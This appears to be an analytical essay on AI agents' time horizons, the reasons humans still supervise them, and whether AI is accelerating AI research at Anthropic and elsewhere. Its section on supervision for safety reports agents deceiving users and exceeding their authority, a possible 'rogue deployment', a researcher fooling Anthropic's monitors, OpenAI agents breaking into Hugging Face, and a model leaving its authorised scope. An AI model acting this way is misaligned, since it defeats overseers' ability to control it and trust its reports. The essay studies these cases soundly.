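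Results on shorter tasks are the obvious way to choose between these versions, and Naam's figure provides a partial check. His 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment, so OpenAI's unadjusted results must put the 80 percent horizon below that. The common-slope version's estimate of 28 minutes therefore looks too optimistic, while the separate-slopes version's estimate of 16 is closer but probably still slightly high. So agents do seem to fail short tasks surprisingly often, and Naam's estimate of the horizon's length holds up better than the simple line through the long tasks would suggest. It is much harder to say how fast the 80 percent horizon is growing.

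Success falls less on longer tasks than compounding error would predict. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a 46 percent success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21 percent on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35 percent. In March, the same calculation gave 5 percent, and the observed rate was 13 percent. Since then, success has also grown proportionally faster on the longer tasks, where accumulated mistakes should do the most harm. Researchers may be choosing easier work when they delegate something long, so this isn't proof that agents recover from their errors. Still, the 80 percent horizon is so low because agents regularly fail short tasks, and lengthening the task adds less to that failure rate than Komoroske's arithmetic would suggest.

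### When the tasks change along with the models

A benchmark gives each new model the same tasks, but researchers change what they ask for depending on what the latest model can do. OpenAI warned in November that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks people delegated. Suppose a group of tasks contains only monitoring, with a 79 percent success rate, and serving code, with 25 percent. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 percent, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task.

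Some of this may have happened. OpenAI's September report breaks down agents' output by type of work and shows notable increases between January and August in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two types of task with the highest success rates in the November figures. But the amount of research code also grew, and the breakdown covers tasks of every length, so it doesn't show how much the mix changed among those of two to eight hours.

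The same mechanism can hide progress. Suppose the agents in the example improve by ten points on both kinds of task, to 89 and 35 percent. If researchers respond by trusting them with more serving code, so that monitoring drops from four tenths of the group to two tenths, the overall rate falls from 47 percent to 46. OpenAI reported in September that its staff were delegating more high-level work and longer tasks over time. People may also have moved towards harder problems within a group such as two-to-four-hour tasks. This could explain Naam's slow growth at 80 percent success and some of the missing doubling.

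These biases work in opposite directions, and the published totals do not separate them. It would help a great deal if OpenAI kept several hundred real requests from March, along with the files as they stood then, and gave them to each new model. The tasks would stay the same for every model and still have the vague wording and awkward software of real work.

Some vague requests can't succeed as written. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) separates requests that have several reasonable meanings from those that lack information the agent must have. If someone asks for "the latest results" and two sets exist, an agent may pick the wrong one. If the results are in a folder the agent has no way to find, it will almost certainly fail unless it asks.

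Their method creates such requests by taking a clearly specified long task, identifying the information the agent depends on, removing some of it and running agents on the result. The agents' behaviour shows whether the missing piece was critical, led different runs to different outcomes, or didn't matter. Pu and colleagues built 285 tasks this way from three existing benchmarks and gave agents a simulated user to question. Leading models varied widely in how well they recovered. Some asked poor questions, some asked too many, and some misunderstood the answers.

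In OpenAI's records, an exchange that began with an agent's good question could look like an intervention, and a bad guess would look like a failure, even if no errors had accumulated in either case. How much this matters depends on how many requests are impossible as written. If one in ten was, the October calculation would give a 50 percent horizon of 3 hours instead of 2.2, and an 80 percent horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. The 80 percent horizon grows proportionally more because a system that can succeed on at most 90 percent of requests can fail on few of the others and still reach 80 percent. Even so, 26 minutes is only about a twentieth of the nearly nine hours predicted from the benchmarks, which supports Naam's view that his adjustments don't alter the main conclusion.

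### Ten-minute tasks outside the laboratories

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work predates these reports and extends beyond AI companies. In spring 2025, when METR estimated the best model's 50 percent horizon at about an hour, Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why people still did so many ten-minute tasks themselves. People were still writing emails, for example, even though most take less than an hour to write.

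One of the essay's three main reasons is that horizons vary enormously between fields. Judging AI by its chess in the early 1990s would have suggested horizons of hours or even days, though converting chess strength to hours is speculative. By contrast, the simple computer tasks in a benchmark called OSWorld took people a median of about 112 seconds, and the best system completed only a little over 40 percent of them, compared with about 73 percent for people. Epoch AI expected systems to pass 85 percent by the end of that year, so it regarded the low score as temporary.

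The essay also points to reliability. Extending METR's curve for the best model of the time to 99 percent success gives a horizon of less than a minute. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and OpenAI's October figures illustrate the problem. The separate-slope line through them would put the 99 percent horizon at about eight seconds, which shouldn't be taken literally. But many jobs require a success rate of 95 percent or more, and the horizon at that level is certainly far shorter than the headline figure.

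METR's hour-long tasks understate how reliable people are compared with the model. People failed about half of these tasks, which makes them look no better than the model, but many of the failures came from people who lacked the right expertise or gave up. METR's pay scheme also rewarded testers for guessing quickly or moving on to something easier. An employee who gets stuck for an hour usually asks a colleague or tries again later.

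The remaining reason is that real tasks are tied to other tasks. The essay's author went through emails he had received and listed what a model would have needed to answer them. For a message about a possible job, it would have to know whether he wanted the job and when he was free. For a follow-up to an earlier conversation, it would have to know what the two people had said. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but giving it the contents of every conversation would mean recording much of people's daily lives, which would create privacy and security problems.

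Email is a counterexample to the idea that people stay involved mainly because long tasks go wrong. A five-sentence reply gives errors little chance to build up, and a model could write it faster than anybody can type. But even a model that never made mistakes would lack information it needs to write the reply. Splitting a long job into very short tasks doesn't remove this difficulty. In principle, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the economy, but someone would still have to pass results between the tasks and work out which one caused the problem when the whole job failed.

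## Why people remain in the loop

Komoroske treats the need for oversight as a sign that the model can't do the work, but in cases like email, the model may only lack information. People also stay involved because some results are hard to check, because models don't learn a job by doing it, and because people choose to supervise systems that may be quite capable. These causes have different implications for AGI, and counting interventions is not enough to distinguish them.

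### Results that are hard to check

LLMs have become good at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The method suits problems that a program can mark in seconds, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

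Measurements of progress fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to verify. Epoch AI found no similar speed-up on a fourth measure, the WeirdML V2 benchmark. It suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at that kind of set-up, but with only about a year of earlier data, it could easily have missed a change.

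The same division appears in the work agents can do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. In one benchmark, they must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code, but they can run both programs on the same input and compare the results as often as they like. The agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement or understanding what an adversary would do.

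METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks meant to test the kind of judgement that AI research requires. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's. The second task may resemble one based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, which METR (2026) used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

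People outperformed the models at scoring arguments, but the result for evaluation design is less clear. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is set below usefulness. For example, a design might contain a sound idea but need so much rework that a researcher would rather start again. Newsroom America doesn't say where the bar is, so the improvement could mean that models are close to designing usable evaluations or only that their designs are no longer hopeless.

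Unlike a mathematics problem, neither task has an answer key. People judge the results, so a low score on the philosophical arguments may partly reflect disagreement with the judges. This matters less for the evaluations, since METR's researchers design evaluations for a living and should know which ones they would use. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

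Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split between engineering and research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step of a research project and still produce something a specialist won't accept.

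Even in software, a passed test doesn't always mean an acceptable result. SWE-bench takes real problems from public software projects and counts a model's solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR found that people who maintain such projects would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* cites this finding as a caution about METR's own time horizons.

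Maintainers can have good reasons to reject working code. It may be hard to read, for instance, or make the next change harder. A project could write some of these requirements into automatic checks, but others depend on the maintainers' plans for next year. The review on emptysqua.re argues that the most important question about a month-long task is whether it has a "test oracle", a procedure that reliably recognises a correct result. Its author is sure that within five years some LLMs will succeed half the time on month-long tasks that have a test oracle, but much real software work doesn't have one.

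This reason supports Komoroske's conclusion more than any other reason people stay involved. Choosing a research question and recognising a bad argument are part of the intellectual work people do, so a system that does them much worse than people is not AGI. The weakness also has little to do with the number of steps, since an agent may write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake and still have answered a question that didn't matter.

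The shortage of quick checks also gives some reason to expect slow progress. A specialist might mark ten evaluation designs in a day, while software can mark thousands of programs, so the same effort gives developers far less training data for evaluation design than for programming. But models don't necessarily need direct training in every kind of judgement, and a move from clearly below a bar to borderline above it within a year suggests that progress hasn't stalled. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people now regard "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, as the main limit on automated research. On that view, people are needed because their ideas are better, and the rest of the research process could be automated soon after models' ideas become as good.

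### Learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave a different explanation of why companies found it hard to replace people with LLMs. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to help produce his show. He wanted models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten on these tasks, which are self-contained and involve only language. The tasks are also too short for compounding error to explain much of the shortfall.

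Patel argued that the fundamental problem is that a model doesn't get better with practice. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, thinking about what his audience liked and changing how they worked. A model starts each session with the abilities it had at release, plus whatever instructions the user has written. Patel compared this to trying to teach children the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next a longer set of notes, which would never teach any of them to play.

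Patel grants that models can learn within a session. When he wrote essays with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions improved after he rewrote them and showed it the result. It lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses long sessions into a summary so that they can continue. Patel found that it would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

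A worker who learns from corrections could need far less oversight over time than a model that doesn't. Suppose a new editor needs ten corrections in her first week and a fifth fewer in each week after that. Over a year she needs about 50. A model that also starts at ten a week, and never improves, needs 520. A model that needs only five a week would look better than the editor at first, but from the fifth week on it needs more corrections each week than she does, and over the year it needs 260.

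METR's time horizons roughly compare models with people on their first day in a job, because the people METR times have little background in the particular task. The horizons can therefore grow for years without showing whether a model would improve over six months in the same job. This makes METR's chart hard to use as evidence for or against Patel's argument.

Much of the reply to Patel is that users can supply the missing experience as text. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, points out that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of them and give it to the model at the start of every session. Models can take in hundreds of thousands of words or more at once. For the coding problem, Zvi suggests writing a comment in the code that explains why the improvement is there, as programmers do. He admits he didn't know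 whether this worked yet.

This seems right for preferences that people can put into words or show in examples, which probably covers a good deal of Patel's editing. Patel answers that much of what an experienced worker knows doesn't fit in a summary, especially outside software, where less of the work is text. Written memory can also hurt performance. Long contexts lowered accuracy in the running-total experiments even when they contained no errors, and irrelevant files made document editing worse. A model with five years of notes would have to find the relevant one when it needed it.

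Zvi also thinks Patel compares a cheap tool with an expensive employee. Doctors in the United States train for years after university, and many firms hire people whose work won't be worth their pay for a long time. Hardly anyone has put comparable effort into fitting a model to one job, partly because a better model would soon make the effort pointless. If general progress slowed, more companies would find it worth doing. That would automate some jobs, but people would be teaching the models, so this argument answers Patel's doubts about the economic value of current models better than it answers his claim that they lack an ability.

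The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose response Zvi reproduces, thinks the gap is one of degree, not kind. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each example, but in his view both abilities were improving. The difficulty of judging results connects Patel's problem to the shortage of quick checks, because a worker who can't tell whether her work was good can't learn from it, even if she remembers it well.

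Greenblatt added that weaknesses other than a lack of learning were holding models back on most useful tasks in mid-2025. Agents couldn't yet match software engineers who had three hours to work, usually because the agents got confused or used tools poorly. They have since become much better at such tasks. If he was right, the lack of learning should now be easier to see, because fewer other weaknesses hide it. A firm could check for it by recording whether an agent needs fewer corrections in its sixth month on a project than in its first, with the same underlying model throughout.

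In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that learning as well as a human does might take another five to ten years. He expected gradual improvement, as with models' ability to learn from examples in their context, which GPT-3 had demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still extending.

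One commenter on that essay took Patel to be arguing that companies would not need to train so many separate skills into their models if the models could learn on the job. The commenter suggested that this training might be the solution, because a model that has practised enough different tasks may learn how to pick up new ones. Researchers could test this by checking whether models trained on more kinds of task learn unfamiliar ones faster after release, with no further training. Another commenter saw an obstacle in models' mistakes, which are much harder to foresee than those of human students. People learning calculus tend to misunderstand the same few things, so a teacher can prepare for them.

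The most important disagreement for short timelines is over whether AI will speed up AI research before it can learn as people do. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project accepted much of Patel's analysis but gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, against Patel's 2032. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up AI research first, so that an advance that looked years away would arrive within months. Early versions of this learning might be crude, with developers retraining a model every week, and later every day, on data from its own work. Greenblatt also thought that full automation of AI research would probably come before models learned as efficiently as the best people.

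If they are right about the order, Patel's observation is strong evidence that AGI has not arrived but only weak evidence against a short timeline for automated AI research. Coding and running experiments leave detailed written records, so AI research may suffer less from forgetful workers than film editing does. But researchers develop their taste through years of experience, and taste is the part of the work where models are weakest.

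Patel reconsidered his timeline after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Zvi discusses Patel's update alongside those of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano, and describes all three as moves towards shorter timelines. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would be enough to justify such a move, through the mechanism Kokotajlo had described, even for someone who doesn't believe that models have learned to learn.

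### Supervision by choice

People sometimes keep watch over a system that could do the work without them. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake on a share p of its tasks, and each mistake costs L. A reviewer costs r per task and catches a share c of the mistakes. Review is worth paying for when

p × c × L > r.

If a review costs $50 and catches 80 percent of mistakes, a firm that loses $1 million from each mistake should keep its reviewers until the system makes mistakes on fewer than one in 16,000 tasks. If each mistake loses the firm only $500, it should drop them once the rate falls below one in eight. Both firms could be using the same model, so someone who judged its abilities by whether a firm kept reviewers would reach opposite conclusions at the two firms.

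A reader's comment on Marcus's post applies similar reasoning to METR's chart. The commenter argues that a system that succeeds half the time can transform the work of developers who read its output and keep only what works, but would be a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to its customers. The commenter estimates that such a company needs 95 to 99.9 percent reliability, depending on the field.

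A firm also has to find out how reliable its system is. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such failures is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the agent would need to complete about 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. Until then, somebody has to check the results, even if the agent was reliable enough from the start. A new version of the model restarts the count, at least in part, so rapid progress can prolong the need for human review.

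Law and blame matter as much as skill in some work, such as filing tax returns. Patel used taxes as his test of a capable computer agent, and a commenter replied that nobody would let AI file their taxes when a mistake can bring fines or prison. Zvi disagreed, because people with complicated taxes almost never file a perfect return anyway. Accountants at a prestigious firm had once left out his city tax. He expects the public to hold AI to a much higher standard than people, as it does with self-driving cars, and expects AI to meet that standard.

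A taxpayer may have to approve returns prepared by a system that makes fewer mistakes than her accountant. Her signature would show who is responsible for them. Company directors likewise sign accounts they could not have prepared themselves, and nobody concludes that the accountants lack ability. Legislators could also require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, which would keep people in the process however capable the systems were.

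Even a very capable tax agent would stop to ask some questions, as good accountants do. In the forecast by two Anthropic researchers that prompted Patel's test, the agent asks for approval when it is unclear whether something counts as a business expense. An agent that guessed instead would need fewer interventions but would do the job worse.

Developers also supervise agents for safety, and this reason becomes stronger as systems improve. METR found that agents at the leading AI companies routinely deceived users or exceeded their authority on hard tasks, to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. METR judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't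 have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

Software does part of this supervision. METR reports that automatic monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A real model would have found this harder, because the monitors would also have seen its reasoning. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes.

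Better agents can therefore create work for people. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, as the company hired new staff and existing researchers changed fields. The increase sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The figure measures research effort rather than the review of individual tasks, but the increase does not suggest that the agents had become less capable.

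OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that the company dropped the model's planned October release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Whether this was a lack of ability depends on why the model went too far. If it misread its instructions, it failed at something competent employees do every day, which adds to the evidence against AGI. It may also have understood the limit but been unable to finish the task within it. METR observed that agents overreach on hard tasks, which suggests that this happens often, and a more capable model would have less reason to overreach. But a model might also understand the limit and be able to work within it, yet ignore it anyway. In that case, more ability would make supervision more necessary.

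Outsiders can sometimes tell these cases apart. A clearer instruction should stop the behavior if the model misunderstood, and an easier version of the task should stop it if the model was stuck. A model that hides what it did probably knew it wasn't supposed to do it. METR rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and by what it did to avoid detection. OpenAI would need to publish similar details about GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone else could say how much of its unreliability came from incompetence.

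The definition of AGI matters here too. An employee can be brilliant and still ignore instructions, so a definition based on cognitive ability could include a system that is too risky to release. A definition based on doing economically valuable work probably could not, since most jobs require people to stay within their authority. The developer of an unreleased model may also know that it can do work no public product can, while everyone else sees only older systems under human oversight.

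The need for oversight can delay AGI even when it isn't a sign that models lack an ability. A company that stops training because it can't supervise its models safely will build the next model later. Forecasters should account for such pauses, but as facts about what companies and governments are willing to do.

### Taking the reviewer away

Editors correct journalists, programmers review one another's code, and auditors check the accounts of firms with excellent bookkeepers, so review alone doesn't show a lack of general intelligence. It is more informative to ask how much worse an LLM's results get without a reviewer, and whether a person's results would worsen as much in the same job.

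Suppose agents succeed on 90 percent of tasks with a reviewer and 60 percent without one, while people succeed on 95 percent with a reviewer and 85 percent without. Removing the reviewer lowers the agents' success rate by 30 percentage points and the people's by 10. Only the 20-point difference counts against the agents, because review adds the other 10 points for people too. The comparison looks less bad for the agents when measured by the relative increase in failures. Their failure rate quadruples, from 10 to 40 percent, while the people's triples, from 5 to 15. A comparison should report both measures, since a firm cares about the number of failures but a forecaster may care more about how much each kind of worker depends on help.

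METR's result on SWE-bench gives the agents' half of a comparison between agents and people. If a project accepted every agent-written change that passed its tests, about half of those changes would be ones its maintainers would have rejected. To interpret that figure, we need to know how often maintainers reject people's code that has passed the same tests. The agents' rejection rate would be 30 percentage points higher than people's if maintainers rejected a fifth of people's code, but only ten points higher if they rejected two fifths. Kirgis and colleagues' two rejected papers need the same context, because specialists also reject plenty of research by people.

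More than half of the successes by OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention, so without that help they might finish only about half as many. Here too, nobody has published the equivalent figure for the company's researchers, who presumably also get stuck on some tasks when they can't ask a colleague.

Ordinary company records can't fill the gap, because managers don't assign reviewers at random. They watch agents most closely on the work that agents do worst, so reviewed tasks might turn out worse than unreviewed ones even if every reviewer helped. Researchers could adapt the design of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

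To measure how much agents depend on people, an experimenter would keep the model fixed and vary the amount of human help. Some agents and some people would work alone, and others would work with a reviewer. Judges would score the results without knowing which setup produced them. A task that can be scored automatically, such as making a script run faster, would be the easiest place to start, but it would understate the value of reviewers, who matter most when no such score exists. Designing AI evaluations would be a better test, though a much more expensive one.

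The length of the trial would also matter. If agents mainly lack judgement, their results should drop as soon as the reviewer leaves, but if they mainly fail to learn, they should compare less well with people after several months. A person whose editor leaves after half a year keeps most of what the editor taught her, while an agent keeps only what somebody wrote down or trained into it. An experiment on new recruits would miss this difference, because they have not had time to learn much either.

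A short trial would also miss the errors that justify supervision by choice. Suppose an agent does as well alone as under review, except that when alone it deletes a customer's records once in 2,000 tasks. A trial of 200 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of including no deletions, in which case the reviewer will seem to have contributed nothing. The firm might still be right to keep the reviewer. Anyone using that decision as evidence about AGI would need to know how often people in the same job delete records by accident.

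## Faster AI research with people still involved

AGI could arrive soon even if AI systems still need supervision, because supervised systems may speed up AI research. Better models would then arrive earlier, and they may need less supervision and speed up research further. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

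Anthropic's own figures describe such a halfway stage. The company rates AI's role in its research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, AI at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work in August 2026. It led 26 percent, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means that AI could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. AI did not reach full autonomy in any area.

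About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checked each action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. These numbers presumably don't include the time researchers spend reading results and redirecting their own agents, but people clearly aren't checking most of what the agents do.

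### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the best outside evidence on whether supervised agents speed up progress. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to a summary that Zvi reproduces, the evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used to train models, staff numbers, lines of code, spending on agents and about 15 interviews with key staff.

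The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Outsiders can't reproduce this estimate from public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment covered three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. An earlier estimate that excluded the newest models was about 1.7. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

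METR's overall judgement is a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is less precise than the measurement, and AP reports some disagreement within the team.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report's opening. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

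Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in making its progress look fast, but its earlier public statements seem to have understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR compared that month's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

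### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI use accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI use would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 gained. The pace without AI use would then have been 1.18, so AI use would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 times with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the total acceleration, and 2.1 times with its high figure of 3.

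Staff told METR that this gain came mainly from AI assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish reads the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and individual productivity gains differ from gains for the whole company.

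Controlled trials support that caution. In a study of open-source programmers in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19 percent longer. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18 percent for programmers from the first study and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both estimates are statistically compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI probably helped by late 2025, and that gains may have been much larger for the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment. These trials used older models than Anthropic's staff had in October 2026.

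The amount of code is another possible measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. A commenter on Kwa's post says that code can increase faster than results because a team that can produce code more easily tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

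### Reasons to expect a smaller gain

The index favours tasks that are easy to verify, so METR acknowledges that the index may overstate the acceleration. Skill at choosing a research direction or judging an argument would barely affect the scores, so models could improve twice as fast on the index while improving much more slowly at the judgement they still lack.

METR also says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25 percent faster than METR measured for that period, the increase in pace would be 1.5 times, not 1.9, even if every score since October 2025 is right.

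Money may explain some of the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Steady growth can explain steady progress, but an acceleration needs inputs that grow faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That leaves staff, data and the computing power used for experiments as possible causes, but METR's figures on these are not public.

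The effect of AI use is also hard to separate from the effect of spending. A company that runs ten times as many agents gets more help from AI because it has paid for more. If spending stopped growing, some of the gain METR credits to AI would probably stop growing too.

Better training methods are another possible explanation. Epoch AI attributes the general acceleration it found in April to reasoning models. But the first of these appeared in 2024, so they had already raised the pace during METR's comparison period. They can explain a further increase after October 2025 only if the method for training them was improving faster by then. METR acknowledges that causes other than AI use probably played a large part in late 2025.

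These objections make a figure near 1.3 more plausible than the confidence interval suggests. None of them gives much reason to think that progress at Anthropic has slowed.

### How people limit the pace

The work that people still do puts a ceiling on the speed of research. Suppose a project used to take one year, and AI makes a share s of the work k times faster. That share now takes s/k of a year and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the pace of the whole project rises by a factor of

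1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the factor for several values of s and k.

| Share of work accelerated | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

A sceptic can point to the first row, where people must do half the work themselves, so even infinitely fast agents would only double the pace. In the second row, making agents a thousand times faster at their share instead of ten times would raise the overall speedup only from 3.6 to about 5 times. Time spent waiting for experiments to run also counts as work that AI has not accelerated.

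Someone who expects AGI soon can answer that a 3.6-fold speedup is already large, since ten years of research at the old pace would take less than three. The speedup also grows quickly as AI takes over more of the work. If AI's share rises from 80 to 90 percent and agents are still ten times as fast, the speedup rises from 3.6 to 5.3.

Research can look more dependent on people as it speeds up. In the case with a 3.6-fold speedup, people do a fifth of the original work at their old speed. That work goes from 20 percent of the project's time to 71 percent because the rest takes less time. An observer who sees researchers spending most of the project on things AI can't do might conclude that AI contributes little, even though the project finishes in 15 weeks instead of a year.

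The formula also helps explain Anthropic's figures, if the shares of work in Anthropic's index roughly match shares of working time. If agents did the 26 percent of work they led in no time and sped up nothing else, the pace would rise only 1.35-fold. AI could instead produce the 1.6-fold rise implied by METR's guess by making 90 percent of the work about 1.7 times as fast, which fits what staff told METR about assistance. A twelvefold gain on about 41 percent of the work, with no gain elsewhere, would have the same effect, so some employees could be right about their own tasks without the company moving 12 times as fast. The match is rough because models also improve through more compute, which the formula leaves out.

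This makes Kwa's eightfold increase in code look less impressive. If half of a researcher's time went to work other than coding, and useful code could grow only in proportion to that work, useful code could at most double. For it to grow eightfold, the other work could have taken no more than an eighth of the time. It seems more likely that much of the new code is longer than necessary or tests ideas that people would once have dropped.

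Two changes would make the formula more realistic. The first is to include the time people spend checking agents' work, which lowers the speedup. If checking adds a tenth of a year to the project in which AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, the factor falls from 3.6 to 2.6. The second is to allow for researchers changing how they work, which could raise the speedup. A team with cheap agents might run 20 experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, and so do less of the work that only people can do well.

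### Whether the gains can feed themselves

Doubling the pace once would halve the time left until AGI, and a pace that kept rising would shorten it much more. Cunningham and colleagues examine what it would take for the pace to keep rising in a paper published seven weeks before METR's assessment.

They describe a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Working against it, new ideas usually get harder to find. The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent:

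- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much effective research effort grows when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

If the product is above one, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and compute stay fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below one, progress slows unless those inputs grow.

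They roughly calculate that the loop would sustain itself if research productivity rose at least 15 percent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the actual rise since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 percent per point, so the loop would not yet sustain itself, though they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger. The 9 percent figure is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so any errors in those reports affect it too. If engineers exaggerate their gains, the loop is further from the threshold than the estimate suggests.

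A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a good deal. Nine percent is 0.6 of the 15 percent required. In a simplified version where the strength stays at 0.6, each gain from outside the loop leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times the original, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if staff and compute stopped growing, so it is not enough by itself to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

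AI research could in principle reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration without removing people from the process. The threshold is defined for a fixed number of researchers, so a constant staff of supervisors could oversee the acceleration. Full automation would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas might get harder to find faster than models got better at finding them.

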